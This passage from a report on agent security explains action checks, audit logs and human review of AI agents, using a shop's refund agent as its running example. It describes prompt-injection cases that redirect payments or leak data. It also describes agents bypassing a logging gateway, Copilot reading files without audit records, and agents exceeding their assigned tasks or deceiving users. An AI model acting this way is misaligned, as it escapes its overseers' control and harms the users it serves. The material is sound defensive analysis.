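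Ji and colleagues do not think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, since they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks. Their figures also describe the April 2026 version. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier now receives more context, such as whether a destination is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Anthropic has also added a category of actions, including sending secrets outside the organisation, that the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks.

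### Injection tests with and without the check

Trajectory Labs ran a test of auto mode in July 2026, commissioned by Anthropic. The testers wrote 72 scenarios with indirect prompt injections and ran each one ten times, for 720 attempts per model. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or a leak of private data. They also tested OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which has a similar check called Auto-review.

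| Agent | Attacks succeeding without the check | Attacks succeeding with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude result provides little evidence of how well the check works. An average of 0.09% over three models is about two successful attacks in 2,160 attempts, so the check had almost nothing left to stop. Auto mode also scans tool results for injections and warns the agent about them, and that scan, rather than the check, may have stopped those two attacks. The Codex result is more informative because the check cut successful attacks by more than two thirds but still let through about 42.

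Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, and that the test left out the safeguards built into both companies' own browser extensions. The testers developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the models they compared. An attack adapted to auto mode may succeed more often. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that a security researcher later succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode in three or four of five runs, though these samples are very small.

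In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. Anthropic supports this comparison with a study of human testers. But Willison wants more independent confirmation of the injection results, and he prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

### Whether a model may authorise an action

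Rittenhouse and Johnson's rule that the model is never the control seems to exclude all of these systems. The main argument for using them is that fixed rules cannot express what a user wants. A rule can allow refunds to customers, but the representative may request a refund one day and an injected instruction may trigger the same refund the next. To separate the two cases, someone would have to write a rule for each request.

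In *Governed MCP*, Son (2026) measured how much a semantic check adds to general rules. The system places its checks in the kernel, the most privileged part of an operating system, so that an agent cannot switch them off from its own process. Most of its layers apply fixed rules to check the call's format, the agent's level of trust and the rate of calls, to detect suspicious text patterns, and to enforce a dozen written principles. The semantic layer gives the proposed call to a small language model and compares the probabilities of "Safe" and "Dangerous" as the next word. It blocks the call if the comparison favours "Dangerous" with more than 90% confidence.

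Son tested the system on 37 dangerous calls and 64 benign ones. It admitted 27 of the dangerous calls without the semantic layer and seven with it. The published scores imply that it blocked nine benign calls in both cases. The semantic layer took roughly a third of a second per call, compared with about 11 microseconds for the fixed rules.

Son wrote and labelled the test alone, and its fixed rules had to cover everything from file access to deception. An organization whose agent has only a few tools can write more precise rules, and such rules could enforce most of the requirements that Hong and colleagues examined. Son's result is therefore good evidence that general rules miss a great deal, but weaker evidence about such specific rules.

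The argument against using a judge is that it is also a language model and has the same weaknesses as the agent it checks. It can give different answers to the same question, and an attacker can mislead it through the text it reads. Withholding tool results from the judge removes one route for such text, but the tool call can still contain words that an attacker chose.

The harm from a mistaken approval depends on what the agent is permitted to do. If the operator enforces permissions separately, a mistaken approval cannot take the agent beyond them. If the support agent may refund only one order, up to $89, the worst outcome is one wrong $89 refund. A coding agent on a developer's computer often has nearly all of the developer's access, so the check becomes the main barrier, and a mistaken approval could let the agent delete a production database. Anthropic still recommends that users review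 high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Letting the model describe and a fixed policy decide

Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, take a middle course. A language model answers five set questions about each proposed call, choosing from a short list of permitted values:

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Does the user want an action, or only conversation? | True, false |
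| Is the user's goal clear? | Clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible |
| Could the action cause irreversible harm or expose private data? | High risk, low risk |
| Does the tool serve the user's goal? | Directly, as a prerequisite, as support, not at all |
| Does the request justify the arguments? | Yes, no |

Ordinary software then checks the answers against a fixed list of rules and applies the first rule that matches. If no rule matches, or if the model returns an invalid answer, the software denies the call.

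In the paper's example, Alice asks her agent to refund Bob $1,500. The agent reads her list of transactions, where Eve has left a note with instructions to send the money to her instead. When the agent proposes the payment to Eve, the model's answers are that Alice wants an action, her goal is clear, the risk is high and the payment tool serves the goal. But Alice's request does not justify Eve's account number, so a rule denies the call and the agent receives the reason. It then proposes the payment to Bob, which the rules allow. The record shows which answer led to each decision, so an administrator can find the mistake behind a wrong one.

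Ma, Hariri and colleagues compared this method with a direct verdict, in which the same model received the same information and answered "allow" or "deny". They tested both on samples of attack cases from AgentDojo and AgentDyn.

| Model | Attacks succeeding, MetaPermit | Attacks succeeding, direct verdict | Tasks completed, MetaPermit | Tasks completed, direct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.20% | 0.61% | 45.66% | 41.96% |
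| Qwen3-235B | 0.00% | 0.25% | 29.25% | 12.75% |

The attack rates are so low that the differences between them probably come from a few cases. The clearest advantage is in completed tasks with Qwen3-235B, where the direct verdict blocked much more legitimate work.

The researchers also submitted each of 50 calls 20 times. MetaPermit's decision was the same in all 20 runs for 42% of the calls, compared with 32% for the direct verdict. The rules always turn the same answers into the same decision, so the inconsistency came from the answers. All five answers stayed the same for only 6% of the calls. Ma, Hariri and colleagues acknowledge that the policy engine cannot verify whether the answers are correct.

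An attacker has to change several answers to get a call approved. In a further test, none of 95 malicious calls passed, even when the attacker knew all the rules. The attack lowered the risk rating for 16.8% of the calls, but the question about the arguments still blocked every one.

MetaPermit's strictness also makes agents less useful on open-ended work. Under attack, agents using Qwen3-235B completed 45% of AgentDyn's shopping tasks without a defence and 9% with MetaPermit. A shop would have to test MetaPermit on its own tasks before relying on it.

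The questions themselves need careful writing. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested a commercial product that also separates the two jobs. A model estimates the probability that a tool call matches each of a list of rules, such as "permanently deletes data", and fixed code decides whether to allow the call, block it or ask the user. Beno compared one-sentence rules with versions that added examples and counterexamples. The results for Jev, the model that the company chose for its product, were:

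| Rule text | Rule matches detected | Harmless actions interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 89.3% | 30.6% |
| With examples and counterexamples | 98.2% | 4.8% |

The one-sentence rules caused so many interruptions because their errors added up. Each rule fired wrongly only about 2.5% of the time, but 23 rules applied to every action, and one false alarm was enough to interrupt it. An operator who tests rules one at a time could easily miss this. The improvement from the longer rules may look larger than it is, because the models that labelled the 2,643 synthetic test calls followed boundaries that only those rules spelled out. But the gain was similar on scenarios that Beno added later, where detection rose from 84.6% to 95.6%.

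A check can also escalate cases it cannot settle. *Token-Flow Firewall* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes TokenWall, which applies fixed rules first, then a small local model, and sends difficult cases to a stronger model or a person. In the paper's tests, 12.5% of 88 attacks still succeeded, and 37 of 38 benign cases went through without a person's help. About a third of the attack cases ended with a request for human intervention, so the protection depends partly on how well people handle those requests.

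### The five cases at the action check

**(a) Harmful content.** Like the permission check, an action check does not cover an answer given in the chat. Google's documentation says that its engine does not intercept ordinary conversation. The check would run only if the agent tried to use the answer in an action, such as sending it by email.

**(b) Hidden instructions.** An action check is well suited to this case. Emailing other customers' details to an outside address does not fit the employee's request to open a ticket, even if her permissions allow it. A check that never receives the ticket's text is also harder for the attacker to influence. It may still miss an injected action that closely resembles her request, such as a reply to the right customer with the wrong contents.

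**(c) A stolen credential.** The check compares each action with the user's request, but here the thief wrote the request, so the refunds match it exactly. A constraint on unusual refunds would also miss them because they are ordinary.

**(d) The wrong batch.** The result depends on what information the check receives. The employee asked for refunds on the orders affected by a late delivery, and the agent proposes several hundred order numbers. A check with access to the courier's records could detect that the dates are wrong. A check designed like auto mode would not receive those records, but it might block the refunds because the employee never named the orders. It would then block a correct batch for the same reason, so she would have to confirm the list either way.

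**(e) The insider.** Each look-up matches the employee's request and falls within her job, so a check that covers one conversation at a time would approve them all.

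## Audit logging

The insider's look-ups pass every check described so far because her job permits each one. They stand out only when somebody counts them over several weeks, which requires a record. An audit log is a protected record of requests, decisions and actions. People and software use it to detect and investigate problems.

### The record of one refund

Take the $89 kettle refund again, at a shop where a manager must approve refunds above $50. A useful record would contain these entries:

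| Field | Entry | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | One number shared by every entry about this refund | Agent service |
| User | The support representative | Identity provider |
| Agent | The support agent, acting for her | Token server |
| Task | Refund one named order, up to $89 | Token server |
| Versions | The model, system prompt and access policy in force | Agent service |
| Data consulted | The order and the ticket, by number | Order and ticket systems |
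| Proposed call | Refund, order number, $89 | Harness |
| Verdicts | Moderation passed, with its score; authorization allowed, with the rule; action check allowed | Each check |
| Reviewer | The manager who approved, and when | Approval system |
| Outcome | $89 sent | Payment system |

Several systems write these entries, and the shared identifier lets an investigator join them. Matching entries by time would fail if the agent handled many refunds a minute. The log should also record when a check did not run, because otherwise an investigator cannot tell a skipped check from one that passed.

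Silverlock recommends recording whether each action read, created, updated or deleted data, and how much. An agent that read ten thousand customer records poses a different problem from one that changed them. The record should also name the person the agent was acting for, so that the organization can look up everything agents did on one employee's behalf.

No entry in the table comes from the model's description of its own work. An attacker who can use a ticket to influence the model's actions can use the same ticket to influence its report of them, so Silverlock allows such reports only as a supplement to what outside components record. The report can also be wrong without an attacker. After refunding the wrong batch, the agent might well report that it had refunded the delayed orders.

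Kodathala's gateway logs its decision before returning a verdict, so an approved call is on record even if the system crashes a moment later. The shop can then log the outcome as a separate entry. An approval with no outcome would prompt someone to check the payment system to see whether the money went out. If the log is unavailable, the agent should refuse to issue refunds, though it could probably still tell customers the shop's opening hours.

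### Why allowed requests belong in the log

A log of only blocked requests omits the most important cases, the successful attacks, because the checks allowed them. In the earlier example of a million requests, it would omit all 50 attacks that the input check missed. The shop also needs records of allowed requests to estimate how often its checks make mistakes and to find permissions that no task uses.

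Zhou and colleagues record passes in SafeShield's Decision Traces for this reason. Each entry records the rule or score behind a decision, the stage responsible, and the evidence that stage consulted. In their test, the system handled 102 of 600 scenarios wrongly, and the traces made it possible to find the stage where each error first became visible. The team did not test whether human auditors could use the traces effectively.

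### A hash chain over four refunds

Someone who steals from the shop may also try to alter the log. A hash chain makes such changes visible. A hash function H gives each record a fingerprint that also covers the one before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. A toy function shows the arithmetic. Let each record be just a refund amount, start from h(0) = 0, and compute

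h(i) = (31 × h(i−1) + amount) mod 997

where "mod 997" means the remainder after division by 997. Suppose an employee later changes the third refund from $95 to $25.

| Record | Amount | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $89 | 89 | 89 |
| 2 | $40 | 805 | 805 |
| 3 | $95, changed to $25 | 125 | 55 |
| 4 | $60 | 944 | 768 |

If the employee changes only the amount, anyone who recomputes the chain gets 55 for record 3, where the log holds 125. If she replaces the 125 as well, record 4 no longer matches, although nobody touched its amount. (The toy function would be useless in practice, since adding $997 to a refund leaves every fingerprint unchanged.)

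Kodathala's gateway works this way, using SHA-256, and also numbers each record. Its verification program recomputes the chain from the beginning and reports the first break and whether it is a gap in the numbering or an altered record.

An employee who can rewrite the whole log can also replace the 944 with 768. The chain is then consistent, so only someone else who has kept the original 944 can detect the change. Deleting the newest records is just as hard to detect, because the shorter chain is still valid. The shop therefore has to send the latest fingerprint regularly to a place that its log administrators cannot alter. If it does so every hour, an intruder can still rewrite up to an hour of records unnoticed.

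*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) adds that outsiders must still trust the operator if the log is kept inside the operator's systems. A customer in a dispute with the shop has little reason to accept the shop's own chain as proof. Trusted timestamping services and public append-only logs can hold the fingerprint instead, without receiving the records themselves.

Even a chain with an outside copy proves only that the records have not changed since the shop sent the fingerprint. A false entry still gets a valid fingerprint. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals because the design cannot guarantee that every event reaches the recorder.

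### Detection, reconstruction and accountability

A log that works well for one purpose may work badly for another. Detection requires a few fields quickly, such as the account, the action and the running total, in a form that software can compare with a limit. It can still work with some detail missing, but not with a long delay.

Investigators reconstructing an incident need detailed logs but can wait for them. To learn why the agent refunded the wrong orders, they need the dates it chose, the records it read and the policy in force at the time. Running the model again may not reproduce the mistake, because its output can vary and the developer may have updated it, so records of the original inputs and outputs are valuable.

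Accountability depends on people as well as records. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviews 122 studies and treats accountability as a relationship in which someone answers to a body that can judge the answer. It distinguishes this from transparency, which may only involve publishing information, with no consequences. At the shop, the log can show that a manager approved a refund, but someone must also have the authority to question the approval and put things right. If managers share an account, the log can't show which of them should answer for the approval, even if every entry is accurate.

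The strength of the evidence also depends on who could have produced it. Kodathala's gateway issues a receipt for each verified message as a QR code that can survive screenshots and recompression. In tests across eight ways of copying or sending the image, 94% of the receipts still verified. None of 25 forgeries made with the wrong key passed. But the gateway holds the same secret keys as the users, so it could have produced any receipt itself. A public-key signature would be stronger evidence in a dispute with the operator, since only the user would hold the signing key.

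### What happens before anyone looks

Suppose a fault makes the agent issue 50 wrong refunds a minute, each for $30. A rule raises an alert after one minute. A person opens it 20 minutes later and takes three more minutes to understand it and revoke the agent's credential.

| Minute | Event | Wrong refunds so far | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The fault begins | 0 | $0 |
| 1 | The alert goes out | 50 | $1,500 |
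| 21 | A person opens the alert | 1,050 | $31,500 |
| 24 | She revokes the credential | 1,200 | $36,000 |

The log can be complete and accurate throughout, and the shop still loses $36,000 unless it can recover the payments. In general,

actions before the stop = rate × (time to alert + time to review + time to stop)

Faster logging would hardly help, because 20 of the 24 minutes are waiting time. If the rule suspended the agent automatically, the loss would be about $1,500. If the agent's only credential expired after ten minutes, the agent would issue 500 wrong refunds. A limit of 20 refunds per task would stop a single faulty task at $600 without needing an alert, but it would also interrupt legitimate batches of more than 20.

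Silverlock makes the same point about data theft. Companies tuned their alerts and rate limits to human speed, but an agent can read a table and send it to an outside address before they finish sampling the traffic. Controls meant to prevent such theft have to run before the agent acts.

Zhou and colleagues ran two versions of SafeShield on the prompts from their filtering test. Both made and recorded the same admission decisions, but only one enforced the rejections. The enforcing version stopped 81.5% of harmful requests, and the other stopped 54.0%, presumably through its remaining output checks and the model's own refusals. The two versions refused similar shares of benign requests, 10.0% and 9.5%. An operator who installs a new check in recording mode, as Kong recommends for testing, should expect no protection from it until enforcement begins.

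### Actions that never reach the log

Logging software records only what passes through it. When an agent in Kodathala's tests used built-in tools to bypass the gateway, the gateway did not log those actions. Silverlock names other gaps, such as encrypted traffic that network monitoring can detect but not decrypt, and failures in the systems that transmit the records.

A gap in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, shows how hard it is to notice missing records. In July 2025, the researcher Zack Korman found that Copilot could summarise a file for a user without the audit log showing that it had opened the file. Korman explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that he found the problem by chance while testing a product that relied on the log. An employee preparing to join a competitor could have used the gap to read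 files without leaving a record, and ordinary users could have triggered it by accident.

By Korman's account, Microsoft rated the vulnerability "important" but not "critical" and said it would fix it by 17 August. It declined to give the flaw a number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, because customers did not have to install anything, and told him it had no plans to notify them. heise online's *AI assistant* (2025) reports that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had described the problem at a security conference in August 2024, so the gap probably lasted at least a year. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) tested the fix with one request and found that the new record listed the files.

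Microsoft's reasoning holds for the software but not for customers' records. The automatic fix made later entries complete but could not restore the missing ones. An organisation that doesn't know about the gap may take the absence of an entry in an old log as proof that nobody opened a file.

A second, independent record is the best way to find missing entries. The shop can compare its agent log with the payment system's ledger each night. If the ledger contains 1,204 refunds by the agent and the log contains 1,198, six refunds took a path that wasn't being logged. This comparison works less well when the agent only reads data, because no money moves, so the order system should keep its own list of which records it released and to whom.

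Cost and configuration can also leave gaps in audit logs. According to Microsoft's current documentation, the standard audit service covers Microsoft's Copilot products automatically, but it records AI applications from other companies only if an administrator turns on pay-as-you-go billing.

### The log as a store of sensitive data

A complete log of the support agent would contain customers' addresses, complaints and perhaps medical details mentioned in passing. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* warns that an intruder who took over an administrator's account could collect these details from the log. Much of the data in the shop's access-restricted order system would also be in the log, with weaker protection.

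| What the shop keeps | What it can find out later | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Exactly what people asked and what the model read | A thief or a curious administrator can read it all |
| Redacted text | Most of the conversation, without names or card numbers | Redaction misses some details and may remove evidence |
| Metadata only | Who did what, when, to which record, and which checks passed | It may not explain why the model acted |

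Metadata would be enough to count the insider's look-ups, but someone investigating the hidden instructions would want the ticket's exact words. Metadata can also be sensitive, since a list of people who contacted the returns desk for a medical device reveals something about them.

The shop can handle metadata and text differently. Microsoft's Copilot audit records list prompts and answers by identifier, along with the files Copilot used, the model version and flags for suspected attacks. Office 365 IT Pros found the text of the answers in separate compliance records in the user's mailbox. The shop could likewise keep metadata on every request and store the text separately, encrypted, for a shorter time. An investigator would need a second person's permission to open the text of one case. *Agent Flight Recorder* supports this kind of arrangement by encrypting the contents of events and disclosing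 them one event at a time.

Deleting personal data from a hash chain would normally break it. Kodathala avoids this by calculating each fingerprint from the decision and a hash of the content, instead of the encrypted content. The gateway can then erase the content, add an entry recording the erasure, and still verify the chain. Someone could still recover a short or predictable message by hashing likely messages and comparing the results with the remaining hash.

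Detailed records can also create legal work. Office 365 IT Pros relays a warning from the law firm Redgrave that the other side in a lawsuit may demand files that the log shows an assistant opened, even if the assistant only briefly accessed them during a search.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets logging duties for "high-risk" AI systems. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system or put it on the market under their own name, from deployers, who use it in their work. A shop that built its own agent could be both.

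| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, in the design | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |

Article 12 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires the logs to help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Providers of other systems must work out which events are relevant.

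The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Microsoft keeps the pay-as-you-go records mentioned above for 180 days, slightly less than six calendar months, so a deployer who relied on them for a high-risk system would have to export them before they are deleted.

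None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, the date *LAAF* still gives, but the EU amended the Act in July. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the amendments postpone Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain all three articles. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to finish the technical standards, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026).

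An ordinary refund agent is probably not high-risk. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and border management as examples of high-risk fields. But if the shop used AI to rate its support staff from the same logs, that system might fall under employment. Data protection law applies to the refund agent's logs in any case.

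*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual technical logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough to comply in high-risk work, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody carried out. This goes further than the wording of Article 12, which mentions the people involved only in its rules for biometric systems. The advice is still sensible for the shop, because a record of the manager's approval is more useful if it includes what she saw when she gave it.

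### The five cases in the log

**(a) Harmful content.** The log can show which account asked about the dangerous chemical and whether the agent answered. If the shop logs only metadata, it will have the moderation verdict but not the question, and a request that moderation missed will look like any other chat.

**(b) Hidden instructions.** If a permission check blocks the email to the outside address, the denied call is a strong sign of an attack, since nobody at the shop asked for it. The shop can use the identifier to find the ticket, then search other tickets for the same text. If the email went out, the log helps the shop work out whose details the email contained. If an operator has another model summarise the logs, the hidden text may reach that model too.

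**(c) A stolen credential.** The log entries name the employee, but someone else used the account. The refunds may look normal, but the sign-in record can contain evidence of the theft. In Splunk's example, a sign-in to Copilot passed authentication but came from a device that the company did not manage. A thief using the employee's company-managed laptop would not leave this evidence.

**(d) The wrong batch.** At 50 refunds a minute, the agent would finish 400 wrong refunds in eight minutes, probably before anyone opened an alert. The log is more useful for the repair, because it gives the shop an exact list of the orders, which staff can compare with the courier's records to decide which payments to reverse.

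**(e) The insider.** A log suits this case better than any check on a single request. The shop can count how many different customers the employee looked up each week and compare that number with her assigned tickets and her colleagues' totals. The count has to include the records an agent read for her. A high count might only mean that she was busy, and by the time it stands out she may already have copied thousands of records.

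## Human review

A log can show that an employee looked up far more customers than her colleagues did, but a person still has to find out why. Reviewers can approve an agent's action before it runs, decide a case that another check has escalated, or examine a sample of the agent's finished work.

### Before the action, on escalation and afterwards

| | Approval beforehand | Escalated case | Sample afterwards |
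|---|---|---|---|
| Example at the shop | A manager approves each refund above $50 | The action check cannot tell whether a customer's photo shows damage | An auditor reads 40 of last week's refunds |
| What the reviewer must see | The exact order, amount and payee, the original request, and the records behind the proposal | The same, and what the check could not settle | The logged request, action and outcome, next to an independent record such as the payment ledger |
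| Time available | Seconds or minutes, because someone is waiting | Minutes or hours, if the action can wait | Days |
| What she can still undo | The whole action, though earlier steps in the task have already run | The same, if the system has held the action | Only what is reversible: she may recover a payment but cannot unsend an email |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the common terms "in the loop" for a person who approves each decision, "on the loop" for one who monitors and steps in on exceptions, and "over the loop" for one who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. A person over the loop can cover very many decisions but notices harm to an individual late. The type of review should therefore depend on the stakes, and a person should approve each decision that exceeds a certain value or affects vulnerable people.

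Oversight can also start before there is an action to approve. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers restricted their agents in advance and planned work with them, and also monitored and reviewed that work. Operators can also make more actions reversible. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents write drafts, do dry runs or move files to a recycle bin where the task allows. The shop could hold each refund for an hour before paying it, so that a reviewer has time to cancel it.

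### Tying the approval to the action

An approval is worth little if the agent can change the request afterwards. The shop can prevent this in four steps:

1. The harness freezes the complete request, as it does for the policy check.
2. The approval screen shows the frozen values, not the agent's description of them.
3. The approval system stores the manager's decision with a hash of the request and an expiry time.
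4. Before the call runs, the gateway computes the hash again, refuses the call if it differs, and marks the approval as used.

If the agent changes the amount after the manager approves it, the hashes differ and the refund fails. Marking the approval as used stops the agent from sending the same refund twice. The gateway should also repeat the permission check at this point, because a colleague may have refunded the order while the request was waiting.

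The hash has to cover everything that determines the action's effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves any code inside the script. Similarly, an approval to email an attachment should cover the file's contents as well as its name.

### What the approval screen shows

A reviewer may not be able to judge an action even from an accurate description of it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. An instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into the report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient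 and the file name is ordinary, so the reviewer can recognise the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer used one screen for 12 decisions, half of them unsafe.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
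| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's restrictions and a full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

About three quarters of the improvement came from showing reviewers more information. The last step, organising the same facts around their effect, may have helped too, but with 20 people per screen the difference in unsafe approvals could be due to chance. Reviewers at a shop would probably do worse, since unsafe requests are rare there and they make far more than 12 decisions in a working day.

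The statement of the combined effect comes from software that tracks how the agent made each file. In a separate test, that software missed seven of 120 violations and was inconclusive on six more. A reviewer who trusts the statement may be less likely to notice what the software missed. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) similarly found that an interface for checking long agent histories raised users' confidence, especially when they were wrong.

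When Hossain and colleagues let the software block actions by itself, the share of attack runs that ended in a harmful action fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. They suggest letting software handle clear cases and send the ones it cannot decide to people, along with a note of what evidence is missing.

### How much people can review

Suppose the shop's agent proposes 2,000 consequential actions a day and a careful review takes two minutes. Reviewing all of them would take about 67 hours, more than eight full-time reviewers could work in a day without breaks. If the shop sends only 5% for review, the 100 cases take about 3.3 hours, less than half of one person's workday.

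The other 1,900 actions then run without anyone looking at them, so everything depends on the rule that selects the 100. In general,

share of harmful actions stopped = share selected × share of those that the reviewer rejects

Suppose 20 of the 2,000 actions are harmful and the reviewer rejects 75% of the harmful ones she sees, which is about the rate for the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment.

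| How the shop selects 100 actions | Harmful actions selected | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1 | 0.75 |
| With a rule that misses 81% of harmful actions | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| With a rule that misses 20% | 16 | 12 |

Auto mode's miss rate was 81% in the independent stress test by Ji and colleagues. The rate was highest on clean-up tasks, at 92.9%, because agents often edited files directly when the usual command was unavailable. Auto mode does not check such edits, so if an operator used it to choose cases for human review, reviewers would not see those edits. The test did not measure how well people would have done on the same tasks.

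The shop should also review some unselected actions at random to find out what its rule misses, though it will learn this slowly. The best rule in the table would leave four harmful actions a day unselected, among roughly 1,900 others. If the reviewer checked 20 unselected actions at random each day, she would find a harmful one only about once every 24 days.

Two agents that make about the same number of mistakes can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human review differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At 2,000 tasks a day and two minutes per review, the difference would be more than six hours of reviewing a day. One likely explanation is that the second system's mistakes were easier to identify.

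### Approval fatigue

The calculation assumes that a reviewer is as careful with the hundredth case as with the first. Anthropic published a test of this in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for what it presented as a coding study. Once in each session, the vendor replaced a permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what.

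Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

The setting was artificial, and the testers had no stake in the project. They may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do damage. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The test counted only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic also sells the product that came out ahead.

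Anthropic's usage data also suggests that people pay little attention to individual permission prompts. Claude Code users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Most prompts concern harmless commands that a careful reviewer would also approve, so the high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they see a danger. Still, people engage more with plans, which come up less often and give them more to judge.

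Many users avoid permission prompts altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. It recommends that prompts show whether the user can undo the action.

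Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because users may choose different modes for different kinds of work, and a model graded the harm.

An independent experiment produced a much higher catch rate (Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond its assigned tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked these seven 59.6% of the time. Some of the seven that they allowed were probably welcome, since nearly everyone let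 the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Without that call, the blocked share rises to about 68%.

The prompts in Yan's study described each action in plain language, and the session was short, which may explain much of the difference from Anthropic's result. But filtering out routine actions did not solve the problem. In a second group, a model approved eight routine actions itself and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants still approved 46.1% of those seven.

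A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. All three groups reported feeling highly in control.

### Automation bias

Even a reviewer who is not tired can trust the system too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. It describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. If managers can approve a refund with one click but must fill in a form to reject it, the shop is encouraging them to approve.

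In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a hidden defect. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The participants fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

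In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required tests, but many of their checks were too general, such as rerunning the example provided. To expose the billing defect, a participant could enter a charge and an equal refund and see whether the balance was zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of a defect but did not recognise it.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. A refund is usually easier to check than a program, but if each of the shop's reviews took 10.8 minutes, 2,000 reviews a day would take 360 hours.

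People also find it hard to notice when an attacker has turned an agent against them. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 participants do realistic tasks with compromised agents, and only 8.6% noticed the deception. Experts did worse than other participants in some scenarios. The researchers recommend warnings that interrupt the work and take little effort to verify.

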